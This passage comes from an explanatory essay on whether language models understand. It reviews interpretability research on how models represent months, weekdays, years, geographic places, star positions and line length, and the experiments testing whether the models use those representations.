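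Beckmann and Queloz add that a model usually runs many mechanisms in parallel, from memorised answers and crude shortcuts to general procedures. Othello-GPT, for example, seems to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game. If they are right, a model can contain a correct procedure and still give wrong answers when another mechanism dominates. This possibility is a direct objection to Zadrozny's inference from errors.

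Others think that neither behaviour nor internal structure of this kind would be enough to show understanding. John Searle argued in 1980 that a person could follow rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese. Bender and Koller (2020) similarly deny that a language model can learn meaning from text alone. Blaise Agüera y Arcas disagrees, arguing in 2022 that statistics do amount to understanding in any sense we could test. This dispute matters less for "Look and Say" than for ordinary language, because the digits don't refer to anything outside the puzzle.

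To help explain network A's errors, researchers could look for a part of the hidden state that tracks the length of the current run, and then change it. If the input contains 222 and they set the length to two, the network should write 22 instead of 32. They could do the same for the network's position in the input. If both changes worked on strings of 15 digits, and only the position tracking failed on longer ones, the network would be counting runs correctly but losing track of its position in the input.

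## Months, years and positions: shapes that can be predicted and tested

The months repeat every year, historical years run in one direction, and every place has a latitude and a longitude. We can therefore predict what shape the embeddings of these words should form and where each word should fall on it. Checking both is a much stricter test than looking for loops. A persistence diagram is the same whatever order the months take around a circle, but twelve randomly placed labels would fall in calendar order only about once in 20 million tries, counting rotations and reflections as the same order.

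### Weekdays and months on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for such shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each hidden state as a weighted sum of only a few of them. It tends to cover a circle with many similar directions, so Engels and colleagues clustered similar directions and examined the part of the hidden states that each cluster accounted for. They found the weekdays and the months in order around circles in both models, and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 as well.

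A model can have such a circle without being able to use it. Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". GPT-2 did no better than guessing, despite its circles:

| Model | Weekdays, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

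To test whether Llama and Mistral use their circles, Engels and colleagues changed the hidden state at the word for the day or month. They fitted a linear map from its first five principal components to a circle. For example, in a prompt about Monday, they moved the point to Thursday's position and replaced the rest of the hidden state with its average over all prompts. If the model relies on the circle, it should answer as if the prompt had said Thursday.

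In the early layers, moving the point to another day's position on the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about that day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score exceeded the old one's by 2.58 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1. With the plane that the autoencoder had found, the difference was 2.01. When Engels and colleagues moved the point off the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

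The rest of the hidden state was only an average, so two coordinates must be enough for the model to identify the day in the prompt. But the experiment doesn't show that the model finds the answer by moving around the circle, because it could read "Thursday" from the angle and then do the addition in some other way.

### Six months after August is fourteen

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of these models, does the sum differently. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

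The model combines the month and the interval in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the month's own token throughout the model. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

They then copied part of the hidden state from one prompt to another. When they copied it from the August question into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to write 14, not 2 or "February". Across all the month questions, the model wrote the predicted sum over 60 percent of the time, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, an error they can't fully explain. Copying from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February", and such transfers worked about as often as the model normally gets month questions right. Even for questions the model got wrong, such as twenty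 months after October, the copied state gave the correct sum (here 30) 63 percent of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

The model also uses circles to do the addition, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. On a circle of period 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 share a point, so the angle gives the last digit. Feucht and colleagues traced much of this computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in the layer's feed-forward part. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours.

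This fits the earlier interventions, since changing the month's position on its circle would change which number enters the sum. It also fits Engels and colleagues' report that Llama and Mistral fail at plain questions such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", which pose the same problem as the weekday prompts. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and didn't work out how it turns 14 into February. The circle of months may still have a role in that step.

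### Deriving the circle from word counts

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why the months form a circle. It starts with static embeddings, which are learned only from how often pairs of words occur near each other.

Let M be a table with a row and a column for each month. The entry for months i and j is roughly log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)), where P_ij is how often the two occur together and P_i and P_j are how often each occurs. The entry is positive when the two months occur together more often than they would by chance. Word2Vec finds vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce such a table for the whole vocabulary.

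Suppose the entry depends only on the interval d between the two months, counted the short way around the year, and call it c(d). January's row is then

c(0), c(1), c(2), c(3), c(4), c(5), c(6), c(5), c(4), c(3), c(2), c(1),

and each later row is the one above it moved one place to the right. A table like this is a circulant matrix.

An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers that M only rescales. Number the months from 0 to 11 and try the wave v_j = cos(2πkj/12), which goes through k full cycles in a year. Multiplying M by this wave gives, for month i,

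Σ c(d) · cos(2πk(i + d)/12),

where d runs from −5 to 6 and c(−d) = c(d). The cosine of a sum splits into a product of cosines minus a product of sines. The sine terms for d and −d cancel, and the one for d = 6 is zero. What remains is λ_k · cos(2πki/12), with

λ_k = Σ c(d) · cos(2πkd/12).

The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_k. The same steps work for the sine wave and give the same eigenvalue, so for k from 1 to 5 the waves come in pairs.

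The best vectors with r coordinates use the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The wave with k = 0 has the same value for every month, so subtracting the average vector removes it. If the pair with k = 1 has the next largest eigenvalue, the best two-dimensional embedding puts month j at

√(λ_1/6) · (cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12)).

These twelve points lie on a circle in calendar order.

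For example, suppose c falls evenly from 6 for a month with itself to 0 for months half a year apart. Then λ_1 is 14.9, λ_3 is 2 and λ_5 is 1.1, while λ_2, λ_4 and λ_6 are zero. The circle accounts for 83 percent of the variation between the months, and the faster waves add small ripples in further dimensions.

To produce this circle, co-occurrence must depend only on the interval between months and also fall off suitably as that interval grows. If January and July were interchangeable in texts, along with every other pair of months half a year apart, λ_1 would be zero, and the calendar could go twice around the circle, with January and July at the same point. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found a roughly exponential fall, for which slower waves always have larger eigenvalues.

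The predicted circle matched both static embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. "May" was out of place in the static embeddings because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when computing the principal components. Gemma could use context to distinguish the month from the verb.

### Erasing the months' co-occurrences

If the circle depended only on texts that mention two months together, removing that information should destroy it. In their abstract, Karkada and colleagues describe this test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the table of co-occurrences, setting every entry for a pair of months to the value expected by chance. This is a milder change, because deleting the sentences would also have removed co-occurrences involving other words, such as "ski" near "December".

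After the edit, the months still formed a circle in the right order, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words and 1,000 coordinates per word. Their dot products also stayed close to the original table entries. The information about when each month falls came from seasonal words such as "ski", which occurs more often with winter months, and "beach", which occurs more often with summer ones. The edit changed only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, too few to shift its leading eigenvectors much. Limiting the number of coordinates matters because, in the simplest version of the theory, vectors with enough coordinates would reproduce the edited values and lose the circle.

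Karkada and colleagues then used a vocabulary of only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again without the month pairs. The circle reappeared, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". The circle of months therefore reflects how texts describe the seasons, not just habits of listing months together.

### Years along a curve and places on a map

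Years also co-occur less the further apart they are, but they don't wrap around, so the same theory predicts an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found such a curve for the years 1700 to 2020. It has kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss the wars that those years don't follow the general pattern. A weighted sum of the waves can approximate a straight line, which explains how a linear probe can recover the year from a curve.

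In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to predict positions and dates from Llama 2's hidden states for names. With the largest model, the predictions accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world (an R² of 0.91) and 84 percent of the variation in when historical figures died. For places within New York City, the figure was only 36 percent. They concluded that such models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

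A simpler explanation is that the model might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe could learn from its training labels where each country belongs. When one country at a time was left out of the training data, the probe placed the missing country in roughly the right direction but not at the right position.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static embeddings. The table covers 5,984 places, and its third column gives the median distance between the predicted and true positions.

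| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| One static vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

The static vectors recover much of the map without processing the name in context. Some of the clues in them have little to do with geography. For example, names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred". The comparison favors the second row because Barenholtz supplied the right article for each place, whereas a language model must work out which place a name refers to.

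A probe can also reach a high R² without distinguishing between places in the same country. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's true country gives 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between Llama's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, every representation did worse than guessing the average position. Llama clearly has more geographical information than the static vectors, but the probe mostly recovers which country a place belongs to.

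### Stars, constellations and temperatures

A flat map has to cut the globe somewhere, which puts some neighbouring places at opposite edges. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, a 2026 study of text embeddings, found signs that they represent longitude non-linearly. Star positions in the night sky allow a more direct test because they are points on a sphere.

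Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, put the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". They recorded the hidden states of seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters and reduced them to eight principal components. They fitted a linear map from these components to positions on the sky sphere, leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position. In six of the seven models, the best layer gave an R² between 0.65 and 0.85 and a median error between 12 and 21 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for random guesses.

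Two controls compared the sphere with alternatives. If the models used a flat chart, the coordinate that jumps at the chart's edge should help explain the distances between hidden states, but its contribution was zero or negative. If they placed stars in three-dimensional space, more distant stars should lie farther from the centre, but Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no consistent sign of this.

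Much of the accuracy could come from constellations, as it does from countries for places on Earth. Leaving out the star Rigel still leaves Orion and its other bright stars in the training data. The best median errors are also about the size of a constellation. Leaving out a whole region of the sky would be a harder test. The prompts also have the model name a neighbour, so two objects may have similar hidden states just because the model is about to name the same constellation for both. With more general prompts, such as "the age of X is estimated to be", the sphere almost disappeared from the top eight components.

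Berdnikov and Liokumovich didn't change the hidden states, so we don't know whether the models use the sphere. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because the seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, did poorly in this test but located more than 70 percent of the objects to within one degree when asked for their coordinates.

The shape of one set of words can also predict the shape of another. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 expressions for states of water with Celsius temperatures in a small Gemma model. It tested whether the steps between water expressions, such as "icy water" to "boiling water", relate to one another in the same way as the matching temperature steps, such as 1 °C to 100 °C. The rank correlation was 0.62. With shuffled labels, the correlation averaged 0.31, because steps that share an endpoint are always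 similar, and it exceeded 0.41 only one time in twenty. The model arranges the two sets partly alike, even though the texts used to obtain the water vectors contained no numerical temperatures.

### Counting the characters in a line

Some documents, such as old emails, have lines wrapped at a fixed width. Wrapped at 40 characters, the Gettysburg Address begins with the line "Four score and seven years ago our". That line has 34 characters, and a space plus "fathers" would add eight more, so "fathers" goes on the next line. A language model receives tokens instead of characters, and it has to infer the width from earlier lines.

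In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The company first published the study in October 2025. They averaged the model's hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 characters. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variation. A straight line would need either very long vectors for high counts or tiny gaps between neighbouring counts.

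The model finds the end of the line in three stages:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens to estimate the current count.
2. The newline tokens carry a similar curve for the width of the line. Another attention head rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. It therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full. Other heads do the same with different offsets, and together they give the number of characters left.
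3. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

The second stage depends on the curve. If the counts lay along a single line, a dot product would multiply the count by the width, and the result would keep growing with the count instead of peaking when the two nearly match. The rotation raises the cosine between matching points on the two curves from at most about 0.25 to close to 1, while a randomly chosen head in the same layer produces almost no alignment.

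Gurnee and colleagues also removed the six dimensions, which made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. In another test, the line had 42 characters, the limit was 50, and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Replacing the average state for 42 with the average for other counts changed whether the model started a new line. These tests show that the model uses the count stored in those dimensions. The evidence that it uses the curve's shape comes mainly from the rotation, which the researchers calculated from the attention heads' weights.

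They then used this account to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a new line, although the line's length was the same. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had only a moderate effect, and the few most disruptive ones were mainly from code.

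### Statistics of text or a grasp of time

On one reading, these shapes reflect only the statistics of text, not an understanding of time or space. The strongest evidence is that static embeddings have them too. Months form a circle in Word2Vec, which computes nothing about dates, so the same circle in a language model can't show that the model understands the calendar.

On the other reading, a structure that mirrors the world and helps to compute answers is part of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz make this kind of argument about Othello-GPT's representation of the board. The statistical origin of the circle doesn't refute their argument. "Ski" often appears with "December" because people in the northern hemisphere ski in winter, so a model that learns these statistics also learns something about the seasons.

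The interventions test whether models use these representations, not how the representations arise. They show that Mistral and Llama read the day or month from its circle and that Claude uses its character count, whereas GPT-2's circles apparently don't help it with calendar sums. Nobody has yet run the experiment for the sky. Reading the day from the circle also need not depend on the circle's shape, since seven well-separated points in any arrangement could identify the day named in a prompt. Llama does the next step of the calculation with ordinary addition.

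Instructions can also change the usual circle. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the only valid order of the weekdays was a scrambled one. In a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, the distances between the days' hidden states then had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the usual one. When the researchers replaced one day's hidden state with another's, the model answered with the day that followed the inserted day in the new order. When told that the days formed a tree, the larger models arranged them by depth, and persistent homology no longer found the dominant loop that a cyclic order produced. A smaller Qwen model kept the usual circle despite the instruction.

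This counts against the idea that a model simply looks up a stored map of the week. It is also hard to explain with a purely statistical account, since word counts from the training text can't supply an order the researchers have just made up. But it isn't evidence that the model fails to understand the week, because a person told to use a new order would do the same.

Whether using such a structure counts as understanding depends partly on the definition, and the interventions are irrelevant under a purely behavioural one. Computing 14 as an intermediate step doesn't settle the question either, because many people would also work out six months after August by adding 6 to 8, subtracting 12 and naming the second month.
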